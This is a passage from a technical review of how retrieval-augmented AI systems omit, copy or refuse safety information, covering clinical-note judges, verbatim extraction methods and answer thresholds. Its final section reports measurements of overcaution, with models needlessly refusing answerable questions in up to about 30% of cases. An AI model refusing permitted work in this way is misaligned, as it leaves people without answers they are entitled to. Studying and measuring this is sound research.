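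On code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 23.4 or 44.7, depending on the prompt, because it raised many false alarms. With either prompt, it found at least 92% of the missing lines, but it listed 13 or 26 lines per test when fewer than four were missing.

Much newer models still often fail to notice missing parts in pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 452 images edited to remove an essential part of an object. The models correctly reported the part as not visible in 40–70% of the edited images, but were right about 94–99.8% of the originals. They may report what they expect to see, but a test on images is weak evidence of how they would review text.

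Comparing two copies of a poem is also much easier than reviewing an answer. An answer about the filter is a new text that rightly leaves out nearly all of the manual, so the reviewer has to judge which omissions matter. Fu and colleagues warn that even a model that solves their benchmark may not handle such cases.

### LLM judges and clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests this harder task on clinical notes. Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran the study at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and one of the detectors they recommend is their own design. They released their benchmark, prompts and most of the judges' output, so others can check the results.

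The notes are the kind that AI scribes draft from listening to a consultation. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Their companion study of three commercial scribes found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also fabricated physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

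To test whether a judge can find an omission, researchers need notes with a known gap. Fox and colleagues could not use clinicians' existing notes as a standard, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. They therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and planted one error in each copy. This gave 500 pairs of notes from 117 simulated consultations. The flawed copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202.

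They compared eight judge designs, all using one GPT model with its reasoning turned off. The designs cover every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and whether it runs once or eight times.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is based on whether the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin:

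D = (W + T/2) / N

W is the number of the N pairs in which the flawed note scores lower, and T is the number of ties. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when given that note alone, as it would be in practice.

| Judge design | D, added or altered content | D, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
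| Support, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
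| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did well on added or altered content, but none did much better than chance on omissions, in large part because of ties. The judge that scored each note once for support and completeness gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, D = 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

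The single-note results are worse. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness raised detection to about 40%, but the judge then also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes. A Gemini model showed the same gap between omissions and other errors but was more useful on single notes, where one design detected about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. Reasoning couldn't be turned off in the Gemini model, so it's unclear whether the model or the extra reasoning made the difference.

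Human reviewers don't seem to miss omissions more often than other errors. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, about the same as for other errors. That study used a different task, and the doctors still missed most errors of both kinds.

The grading instructions can also hide omissions. In *IatroBench*, the medical benchmark that scores harm from omission, a Gemini judge found no such harm in 86.6% of the responses where a more structured evaluation by Claude Opus had found some. Two physicians using the same rubric as the Gemini judge agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, or better. The rubric limited how harshly a grader could score a refusal that referred the patient to useful help, so replacing the judge with a person would not have fixed this.

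### Why a list of facts helps

Rewording the instructions did little for the clinical judges. Composo's production judge had an instruction not to count omissions as errors, and deleting it didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but with a false alarm rate of 12.1%. A program that repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the best versions produced no reliable gain on new notes.

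Asking the judge about a specific fact, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", worked better than asking "Is anything missing?", which gives it no text to examine. The judge can answer the specific question by looking for a statement, the kind of task that models already do well.

Fox and colleagues separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each item. On 131 omission pairs, an ordinary judge that scored the whole note had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. A pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the improvement:

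(0.634 − 0.570) / (0.786 − 0.570) ≈ 0.30

The remaining 70% came with the separate verdicts. More reasoning also helped, but an ordinary judge with both a list and a large reasoning budget reached only 0.699.

One objection is that the pipeline resembles how the researchers built the benchmark, since both extract facts from the transcript and check them one at a time. A deliberately simple fact checker, with different prompts and another model to extract the facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs, so the result is less likely to depend on one set of prompts. This doesn't show that independent clinicians would require the same facts, and the researchers call this the study's main unresolved question.

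### Two detectors and the case that defeats both

The study produced two usable detectors. The first is a pipeline that extracts facts from the transcript without access to the note, removes weak ones, grades the rest by severity and checks whether each is in the note. It flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The second is a single prompt, generated by the optimisation program, that instructs a reasoning model to list the facts and check them before scoring the note. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

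| Result | Fact-list pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False alarms on clean notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Neither detector is good enough to approve an answer by itself. Suppose 10% of answers have an omission. With the pipeline's rates, about half of its flags would be correct. But an answer that passed would still have a chance of containing an omission of:

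(0.10 × 0.754) / (0.10 × 0.754 + 0.90 × 0.973) ≈ 7.9%

For the single prompt, the figure is about 7%. A pass therefore lowers the risk only slightly, from 10% to 7 or 8%.

The pipeline's results also support the rule that an answer fails if it gets one hazard fact wrong. Fox and colleagues detected 7.6% of the omissions in a held-out set when they averaged the verdicts on about 38 facts per note and set a cutoff that gave 2.1% false alarms. They detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate when they flagged any absent critical fact. They devised the flagging rule after seeing the verdicts, but it also worked on the larger set.

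Both detectors had trouble noticing an omission when the note stated the fact twice. In 57 of the test pairs, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a restatement elsewhere, usually under another heading. The pipeline caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught four. Arguably the fact isn't missing in these cases, since a careful reader of the whole note would often find it.

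The position of the fact matters more in a procedure. Suppose an answer leaves V3 out of its numbered steps but ends with "V3 must be at 0 bar before anyone opens the housing". A checker that looks for the fact anywhere in the answer would pass it, but a technician following the steps would loosen the bolts before reading that sentence. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but did not test this. In a manual, checking the order of steps would also catch the late V3 instruction.

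Performance also changed on real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with verified omissions and 22.4% of notes in which reviewers verified no failure. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some flags on notes without a verified failure may be correct, because those notes can still be incomplete. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt detected 32.2% of notes with verified omissions, with 5.2% false alarms. A manufacturer would likewise have to set thresholds using its own answers.

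Like other completeness scores, the pipeline's average score is poor at detecting fabrication and distortion. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.661, well below that of all eight ordinary judges.

### Altering the source to trace an omission

*COVERAGE-TRACE*, which alters a fact in the source and measures how much less probable the answer becomes, avoids asking a judge for an opinion. It first calculates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

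ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

X is the source, S is the answer and sₜ is the t-th of its T tokens. The method then compares the original source with K altered versions, X₁ to X_K:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(S | Xₖ)

A small Δ suggests that the answer omits the fact. For the pump, the altered versions could give the wait as 15, 20 and 30 minutes. A 50-token answer might state the 10-minute wait, and the changes might lower the log-probability of "10" by 5 on average. If the other tokens are unaffected, Δ is 5/50 = 0.1. In a 250-token answer, the same drop gives a Δ of only 0.02, so long answers may need a different threshold.

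The test used 80 pairs of summaries of meeting records, with one summary in each pair including a chosen fact and the other omitting it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. With up to three altered versions per fact, four open models reached 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that compared only the texts reached 0.640, though several of these methods were the researchers' own adaptations.

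Altering a single fact gave an AUROC of 0.713 to 0.779. When the researchers mismatched the alterations and the facts, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the signal depends on changing the right fact. It also depends on wording. A summary that repeats a source's phrasing becomes less probable when someone rewords the source, even without changing its meaning. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such rewording, AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624, on 76 of the 80 pairs.

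This drop matters because answers from manuals often paraphrase the text. A low Δ could mean that the answer omits the wait or words it differently. The method could still provide a second check on individual values already on the list of required facts.

### Learning which facts matter

All of these methods work better if someone has identified the important facts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Their data contained 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician would use.

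For a new admission, the system ranks the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. An LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the system reports the ones the summary omits. This took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, roughly a sixth of the cost of having a model judge every sentence.

Two clinicians reviewed up to ten reported omissions per system for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had found them. OmitEHR averaged 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. Learning from past summaries therefore seems to work better than asking a general model what matters. The review didn't measure how many omissions both systems missed, and it counted an omission even if only one clinician confirmed it, which is fairly generous.

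A manufacturer could try the same approach with answers its support engineers have written, but the model could also learn to omit what those engineers tend to leave out. If they rarely mention lockout because experienced technicians know about it, the model will rank lockout low. The same could happen to V3 if few customers have a pump with an accumulator.

In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) present EmbedKDECheck, a cheaper detector that uses small word-embedding models and anomaly detection instead of a large language model. It places pieces of the source and the summary in the same embedding space, then looks for parts of the source with little of the summary nearby. They tested it on French medical texts that experts had validated, and report satisfactory results compared with methods based on GPT models.

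As Lin and colleagues point out, EmbedKDECheck has no measure of clinical importance. An English version scored 0.501 in the *COVERAGE-TRACE* tests, about the same as chance. This suggests that embeddings can miss the loss of one detail from an otherwise similar text, though it isn't a fair test of the French original. An answer that mentions bleeding the accumulator but omits "to 0 bar" would probably look almost complete. The method may be more useful for finding whole missing topics.

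### What carries over to manuals

These detectors were developed on clinical notes and meeting records, so their detection rates don't apply directly to manuals. The advantage of checking specific facts probably carries over, because it comes from the form of the question rather than the medical content.

Manuals may make the list easier to build. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details without a written standard, the models agreed barely more than chance (kappa 0.18). With a rubric and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.66. Manuals already grade many hazards with signal words. A program could probably use these words to draft the list, but none of these studies tested this.

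Checking for omissions would also cost less for manuals than for clinical notes. Extracting and grading the facts accounted for 90% of the clinical pipeline's $0.45 per note, and every consultation needs a new list of facts. A manufacturer needs only one list per question and edition of the manual, so checking each answer against it would cost about five cents at the same prices.

Choosing the right facts is harder with a manual than with a medical consultation. Nearly everything important in a consultation could belong in the note, but only a few of a manual's warnings apply to a task such as changing a filter. Signal words such as "WARNING" don't show which ones apply, and they don't mark an exception for aluminium housings or a warning written into an ordinary step.

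Like the list of required facts, the review has to draw on the complete source, not just the retrieved chunks. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) say that the absence of information from a document justifies a "no" only if the document is complete for a scope that includes everything the question asks about. For example, a drug label's full warnings section can establish that it lists no warning about a particular condition, but one subsection can't. They found that models from three families often treated partial evidence as complete. A reviewer that receives only the filter chapter could make this mistake and approve an answer that doesn't mention section 2.4.

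## Copying source text instead of rewriting it

Checking a finished answer catches only some of its errors. Verbatim extraction keeps the model from writing the important parts by having it select passages from the manual, which the user sees word for word. If the model selects an instruction to wait 10 minutes, it can't change the wait to 2 minutes. But it can still omit that instruction, or select one for a different pump from the one the user asked about.

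### An exact copy can still mislead

Let D be the set of sentences in the retrieved text, A the sentences in the answer, and R the sentences the user needs. Exact copying and completeness are separate conditions:

copied exactly: A ⊆ D

complete: R ⊆ A

An answer can copy the retrieved text exactly and still be incomplete or out of date. For example, an exact copy of the pump's filter procedure is incomplete without section 2.4. If the search returns revision B, the system will copy the old 5-minute wait.

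Copying only part of a sentence can cut off a condition, such as a torque exception for aluminium housings. Even a complete sentence can depend on the text around it. For example, "Repeat this on the other side" is unclear without the previous step.

In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often copied text misleads. They had people check 1,600 summaries, made by 16 systems that each summarized 100 news articles by copying pieces of them, and 30.3% of the summaries had at least one problem. One summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash". The climbers had died trying to reach the summit of Everest, and the clean-up was a separate expedition.

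Most problems were less serious than this. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. Only about 5% of summaries had a false reference or connection. The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, caused the fewest problems. For manuals, this suggests copying section 2.4 as a block instead of picking phrases out of it.

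Choosing the right text is also difficult. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested this on research papers, using 20 queries with five retrieved chunks each. Annotators considered 47 of the 100 chunks relevant and marked the useful passages in them. The best extractor, a small model trained for the task, selected 45% of the marked words, and 65% of what it selected was marked. General language models selected between 41% and 73% of the marked words, but more than half of what they selected was unmarked.

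The paper's title describes the method as "hallucination-free question answering", and copying does rule out invented wording. But the best extractor left out more than half of the text the annotators marked as useful. Some of these omissions may be due to disagreement about what is useful, since Recski and colleagues describe the marking as difficult and subjective. For one query, they kept 2% of one passage and 76% of another.

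### Making the model copy exactly

Telling a model to copy isn't enough to guarantee an exact copy. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) notes that models with this instruction sometimes change the text anyway, and describes three remedies:

- The system numbers the sentences, the model returns numbers, and software prints the matching sentences. This doesn't work for passages that start or end in the middle of a sentence.
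- The system restricts each word the model can produce to words that continue a passage in the source. This requires control over the model's output process, which developers who use a model through a company's online service usually don't have.
- The model writes its copy freely, and software then finds the closest passage in the source and uses that.

The last remedy is the easiest to add to an existing system, but it seems risky for manuals. If the model writes "wait 5 minutes", the closest passage in the manual could be the right instruction or an instruction for a different pump.

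### Line selection on clinical guidelines

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of copying for safety information. The test used three sets of British clinical guidelines.

| Guidelines | Average length | Questions | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University College London Hospital (UCLH), acute care | 746 words | 96 | Lines that clinicians selected from the guideline |
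| Somerset NHS Trust, mostly cancer care | 3,153 words | 50 | Clinicians' own wording |
| NICE, the national guidance body | 5,224 words | 500 | GPT-4o-mini, with expert review |

For each question, a model first chose one guideline from a list of topics. It then received the whole guideline and followed one of four strategies:

- COPY has the model write out the exact sentences that answer the question.
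- LINES numbers every line of the guideline. The model returns line numbers and software prints those lines.
- JuniorDoc uses two steps. The model first answers from memory, as a junior doctor might, and then copies guideline sentences that support, correct or add to this draft.
- Safety has the model copy sentences and label each one as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical to safety.

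Only LINES guarantees exact text, because the model writes none of it. With the pump manual, the model might return the line numbers "31–34, 872", and software would print the four safety instructions and the torque line.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, produced both the LINES and Safety answers to the 96 UCLH questions. Three clinicians compared the two sets of answers with the original guidelines.

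| Clinicians' rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The Safety strategy left out something important in one answer in six, while LINES had no major omissions. For a question about treating pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the Safety answer gave the main drugs but left out the cardiology follow-up and the medicine that protects the stomach from those drugs.

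LINES instead tended to include too much, with additions in 29% of answers. These additions are not fabrications, because they are real guideline text, but they were not needed to answer the question. When asked whom to contact about a patient with pancreatitis, LINES gave the contacts and the criteria for intensive care, then added sections on imaging and ongoing management.

Copying also didn't prevent irrelevant answers. The clinicians rated four of the 96 LINES answers irrelevant, although every word came from a guideline.

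### Why the safety strategy omitted more

The prompts are the most likely explanation. The Safety prompt specifies the "SMALLEST" set of sentences that answers the question, while the LINES prompt specifies the "MAXIMUM" number of relevant lines and instructs the model to include a line when in doubt. The paper's main text describes LINES as choosing a minimal set, which contradicts the prompt in the appendix.

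The study therefore changed both the method of copying and the amount of text requested. The other two strategies help to separate these effects, because COPY also calls for the minimum amount of text and JuniorDoc also calls for the maximum. The table shows the percentage of the reference answer's words that each strategy recovered from full guidelines.

| Guidelines and model | COPY (minimum) | Safety (minimum) | LINES (maximum) | JuniorDoc (maximum) |
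|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH, GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8 | 80.1 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| UCLH, Qwen 32B | 80.5 | 75.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Somerset, GPT-OSS-120B | 52.7 | 49.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| NICE, GPT-5-mini | 89.1 | 87.7 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| NICE, Qwen3-235B | 82.5 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 90.8 |

In every row, each of the two strategies that ask for the maximum recovered more than either of the two that ask for the minimum. This fits the evidence that requests for brevity cause omissions, and suggests that the instruction matters more than the line numbers. A direct test would run LINES with a request for the smallest set and COPY with a request for the largest.

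Line numbers may still help because a model can include seven more lines by writing "12–18", whereas copying them takes about a hundred words, which may make it more likely to stop early. JuniorDoc also asks for the maximum but recovered less than LINES on the short UCLH guidelines.

The safety labels evidently didn't make up for the request to be brief. A label can only describe a sentence the model has already selected, so it can't bring back one the model left out.

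### Longer guidelines and the limits of the study

The ranking changes on longer documents. JuniorDoc recovered the most words from the Somerset guidelines and did best with two of the three models on the NICE guidelines. GPT-5-mini was the exception, but its LINES answers averaged 441 words, compared with 193 for JuniorDoc. Somerset scores are low for every strategy, partly because clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, which copied text can't match closely.

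Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft helps the model find evidence in a long text. For the pump, a draft written from general knowledge would probably mention isolating the machine and releasing pressure, which would lead the second step to section 2.4 even though the user asked only about a filter. Mistakes in the draft matter less than usual because the user sees only the sentences copied afterwards.

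How the text is split into lines may be another reason. The UCLH guidelines average about ten words per line and the NICE guidelines about six, so one sentence can span several numbered lines. A model could select the line with the instruction and miss the one with its condition. Numbering complete steps would be safer for a manual.

A further test gave the models only the NICE sections most similar to the question, about 835 words instead of 5,224. LINES then recovered the most medical terms with all three models. But its recall of those terms was only 72–73%, compared with 85–94% when it had the full guideline. The search step had presumably removed some of the text it needed. (The word-level scores printed for this test are identical to those for the full guidelines, apparently by mistake, so only the medical terms are informative.)

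The absence of major omissions is encouraging, but the test was small and favourable. If 3% of LINES answers had major omissions, a sample of 96 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97⁹⁶). The three clinicians are authors of the paper, and one helped write the questions. They did not see the reference answers. They all agreed on completeness for six of the 12 questions that all three rated, and most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

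The rated answers came from guidelines about a page or two long, which fitted easily into the context. A pump manual with hundreds of pages is much harder to handle, especially if a search component has to choose the chunks first. The study also left out tables and flowcharts, and people cleaned up the extracted text by hand. In one answer about kidney stones, LINES omitted a discharge criterion that required looking at a separate table, and torque values are often in tables too.

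All four strategies end with copied text, although the title presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting. The experiments therefore show which way of copying works best, but they don't test whether copying omits less than an ordinary RAG answer prompted to include everything relevant.

### Extracting text from an aircraft manual

Researchers at Airbus Protect, a safety and security consultancy, and the University of Toulouse tried copying from an actual maintenance manual. In Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025), *SEBRAG*, the model's only output is a call to a small extraction tool:

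substring(document, first word, last word)

The system numbers every word in the retrieved passages. When asked what the WT9 Dynamic, a light aircraft, is used for, it should output substring(doc1, 149, 153), which prints "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

The first test did not require understanding a question. The researchers gave each model a phrase and five passages and asked it to return the phrase's position. When the words were numbered, Llama 3.3 70B gave the exact position 59% of the time, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so 76% of the time. Without the numbers, their scores were 3% and 6%.

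These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well count better. The errors still matter because wrong positions produce exact copies of the wrong text. If the last position is a few words too early, the copied torque instruction ends at 45 N·m and omits the exception for aluminium housings.

The second test used 100 questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the manual and people checked. The table compares SEBRAG with ordinary RAG. The consistency score comes from HHEM, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. The overlap score measures similarity to the reference answer. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

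| Model and method | Consistency with the source | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary RAG | 0.836 | 0.458 |
| Llama, SEBRAG | 0.939 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek version, ordinary RAG | 0.794 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek version, SEBRAG | 0.931 | 0.354 |

SEBRAG's answers were more consistent with the source for both models. But Llama's answers matched the reference less closely, so it was often copying source text that answered the question less well. A two-step version, in which the model first wrote an answer and then located it in the manual, did not consistently improve the results.

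When the researchers made sure that the right passage was among those retrieved, an LLM judge rated SEBRAG as slightly less faithful than ordinary RAG. This is odd because SEBRAG copies text from the source, but the judge's mistakes explain at least part of the result. In one example, all six configurations correctly listed the ways to move the aircraft on the ground, but the judge labelled three of those answers as hallucinated.

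SEBRAG can return only one continuous passage, so it can't fully answer the pump question, which needs text from two chapters, unless that passage contains both parts. It also has to return text even when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. As next steps, the researchers propose extracting several passages per answer and adding a way to report missing information.

### Switching into quotation

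The same group's next method, constrained hybrid decoding (CHyD), lets a model write its own sentences but restricts what it can put in quotations. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the system turns these scores into probabilities. CHyD leaves this process alone until the model produces an opening square bracket, which switches it into extraction mode. From then on, the system changes the scores:

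l′(v) = l(v) if v continues a passage in the source or is the closing bracket

l′(v) = −∞ for every other token

A token with a score of −∞ has a probability of zero, so the model can't choose it. The closing bracket ends the quotation, and the model then writes normally again. The system builds a suffix tree, an index of every possible continuation in the retrieved text, to find the permitted tokens quickly.

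Suppose the model has section 2.4 in its context, and treat each word as one token. It could produce the instruction to wait like this:

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First, | Any token | [ |
| First, [ | Any word in the retrieved text, or ] | wait |
| First, [wait | 10, or ] | 10 |
| First, [wait 10 | minutes, or ] | minutes |
| First, [wait 10 minutes | The manual's next mark or word, or ] | ] |

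The restriction matters in the third row. Suppose the model learned in training that most pumps need 5 minutes, and gives "5" a score of 3, "10" a score of 2 and the closing bracket a score of 0. If these are the only serious candidates, an unrestricted model would write "5" with a probability of e³/(e³ + e² + e⁰), or about 71%. The mask removes "5", which raises the probability of "10" from 26% to e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 88%. In the remaining 12% of cases, the model closes the quotation early.

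The mask permits any continuation in the retrieved text. If the context also included text about a pump with a 3-minute wait, "3" would be allowed after "wait". CHyD therefore can't prevent the model from quoting text about the wrong pump or from a superseded edition.

### How often quotations were exact

Signé and colleagues compared CHyD with two earlier methods, SEMQA and NEST, using three small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. SEMQA asks the model to put quoted text in brackets but doesn't enforce exact copying. NEST copies passages from the source mainly to speed up writing. The table gives the share of quotations that did not appear exactly in the source, with the range across the three models.

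| Questions | SEMQA | NEST | CHyD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, medical exams | 4–37% | 2–28% | 0–2% |
| MESAQA, medical documents | 21–63% | 0–3% | 0–1% |
| QuoteSum, general knowledge | 6–21% | 1–2% | 0–2% |
| SEMAeroSQuAD, aeronautics and space | 4–24% | 1–2% | 0–2% |

When a model is only instructed to quote, its quotation marks are weak evidence that the words are in the document. In one SEMQA answer, the quoted phrase "anyone in the general public" appeared nowhere in the source, which had only "anyone". CHyD's few failures came from tokens that combine the opening bracket with the following letter, such as "[S". These tokens don't trigger the switch to copying, so the model writes freely inside a quotation that looks checked. A developer could catch inaccurate quotations by having a program search the source for every quotation before showing the answer. This also works with models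 whose scores the developer can't access.

Copying exactly from a source does not guarantee a correct answer. For one question, the source gave the number of planes as 117, but NEST's answer was 11, with the second digit copied from the source.

CHyD did not make the models much better at choosing what to quote on the aeronautics questions. When the models had the right passage, their quotations matched the reference answer exactly for 19–40% of questions with CHyD, compared with 18–40% with SEMQA. This measure is strict because an extra word counts as a failure. On a looser measure, whether the quoted text contains the correct answer, CHyD scored 80–89% and SEMQA 83–89%.

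CHyD lost little fluency compared with SEMQA. Its score on a standard measure of word overlap with reference answers, averaged across the four sets of questions, differed by between −1.1 and +0.9 points out of 100, though no people rated the answers for readability. CHyD took about four seconds longer per answer on long texts, a delay a technician would hardly mind. It took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer on MESAQA, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for SEMQA.

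The paper presents CHyD as a method for aircraft maintenance but doesn't test it on a maintenance manual. It uses SEMAeroSQuAD, a set of 1,420 questions about aeronautics and space from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 wrote a sentence around each original answer. A typical question is when the Space Race began, and the quoted part of the answer is "August 2, 1955". Copying a date correctly is relevant to copying torque values and waiting times, but these questions don't test whether a model quotes every step of a procedure.

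### Whether users need a synthesis

A common objection to copying is that people ask an assistant because they don't want to assemble the answer themselves. Maintenance information can be widely scattered. Ha and colleagues cite a study by Avers and colleagues in which a job on one electrical connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 supplementary documents, together weighing about 6 pounds. Copying the relevant lines from these 73 places would still leave the technician to assemble much of the answer.

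In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people rate answers from seven systems, ranging from lists of source snippets to freely written text. The questions included web searches, medical advice and problems that required combining several sources. As answers moved away from the source wording, their perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%. But the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and users took up to three times as long to check the citations.

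Those are the largest differences, but an answer can seem useful without being safe. An answer about the filter might seem more useful because it leaves out section 2.4 and goes straight to the bolts. Copied text has a clearer advantage in that readers can check it faster. Worledge and colleagues point out that a reader checking an exact quotation only has to make sure it isn't out of context. A reader checking a paraphrase must also make sure the meaning hasn't changed.

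One response is to speed up only the search and leave the reading to the technician. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) describes a system that finds tasks in certified maintenance manuals (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul). The system found the right task for over 90% of test queries, and in a study that included ten licensed technicians, it cut lookup time by more than 95%, from minutes to seconds. Technicians have to follow the approved manual, so it makes sense to send them straight to it. But a technician sent to the filter procedure still has to notice "See 2.4" and turn to that section.

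A second option, which Worledge and colleagues call quoted generation, joins exact quotations with a few of the model's own words. In their version, 82% of the words were inside quotations. This could work well for the pump. The model would put the four safety instructions before the filter steps, add a short heading to each group and keep the manual's wording unchanged. CHyD could guarantee that the quotations are exact.

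The words that connect quotations need as much care as the quotations themselves. A model could write "If your pump has an accumulator, [wait 10 minutes]", where the brackets mark copied text, and attach the condition to the wrong step. A check of only the bracketed text would pass this answer because the quotation is exact.

Copying is harder when the instructions differ between variants of a machine. If a user has a cast-iron housing and no accumulator, a rewritten answer could leave out the torque value for the other housing and the V3 instruction, which applies only to machines with an accumulator. A copied answer includes both, and the user has to work out what applies. This seems acceptable for one condition on a bolt, since the user can look at the housing. For a machine with dozens of variants, it would be better for the system to ask for the model number first and copy only the matching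 steps.

For procedures, it seems best to copy whole steps with their conditions and limit the model's own words to headings and transitions. Answers to other questions can copy less. If a user asks why a pump keeps losing pressure, the answer may depend on the troubleshooting table, the inspection intervals and what the user has already tried. The model has to explain how these relate, and copying can protect only the quoted values and instructions.

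## Refusing, repairing and attaching warnings by rule

Copying preserves an instruction's wording, but only if the model selects that instruction. Developers can add software outside the model that withholds an answer, corrects it, or adds the warnings that belong to a procedure. These controls can also do harm. For example, deleting a doubtful claim may remove a step the technician needs.

### When to refuse

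A system should decline when the retrieved text doesn't support an answer. Usually the model or a separate checker estimates the probability p that the answer is right, and the system answers only if p reaches a threshold. The rule behind do Rosario and colleagues' penalty score sets that threshold at k/(k + 1), where k is now the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one wrong answer.

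If a wrong instruction is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should answer only when it is at least 99% sure the answer is right. For a procedure, that means being 99% sure that every safety instruction is right. If there are four and their errors are independent, the system would need to be 99.75% sure of each one, since 0.9975⁴ is about 0.99. Models' estimates of their own confidence are probably too coarse for that.

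Developers can test a system on questions with known answers and count its errors. *RefusalBench* (2025) distinguishes missed refusals, where the system answers without enough evidence, from false refusals, where it declines to answer despite having enough.

Telling a model to refuse when it lacks evidence isn't very effective. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

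If 100 of 1,000 questions lacked evidence, then at the measured rates Phi-4 would give 40 unsupported answers and needlessly refuse 165 questions, while Zephyr-7B-beta would give 83 unsupported answers and needlessly refuse 27. Phi-4 is the better choice if an unsupported answer does more harm than about 3.2 needless refusals, as seems certain when the question is how to open a pressurised pump.

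Larger models also refuse needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had the highest rate, declining 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse too often. Thakur and colleagues used their *Minecraft* questions to test a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way. It acknowledged 89.3% of the missing answers, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

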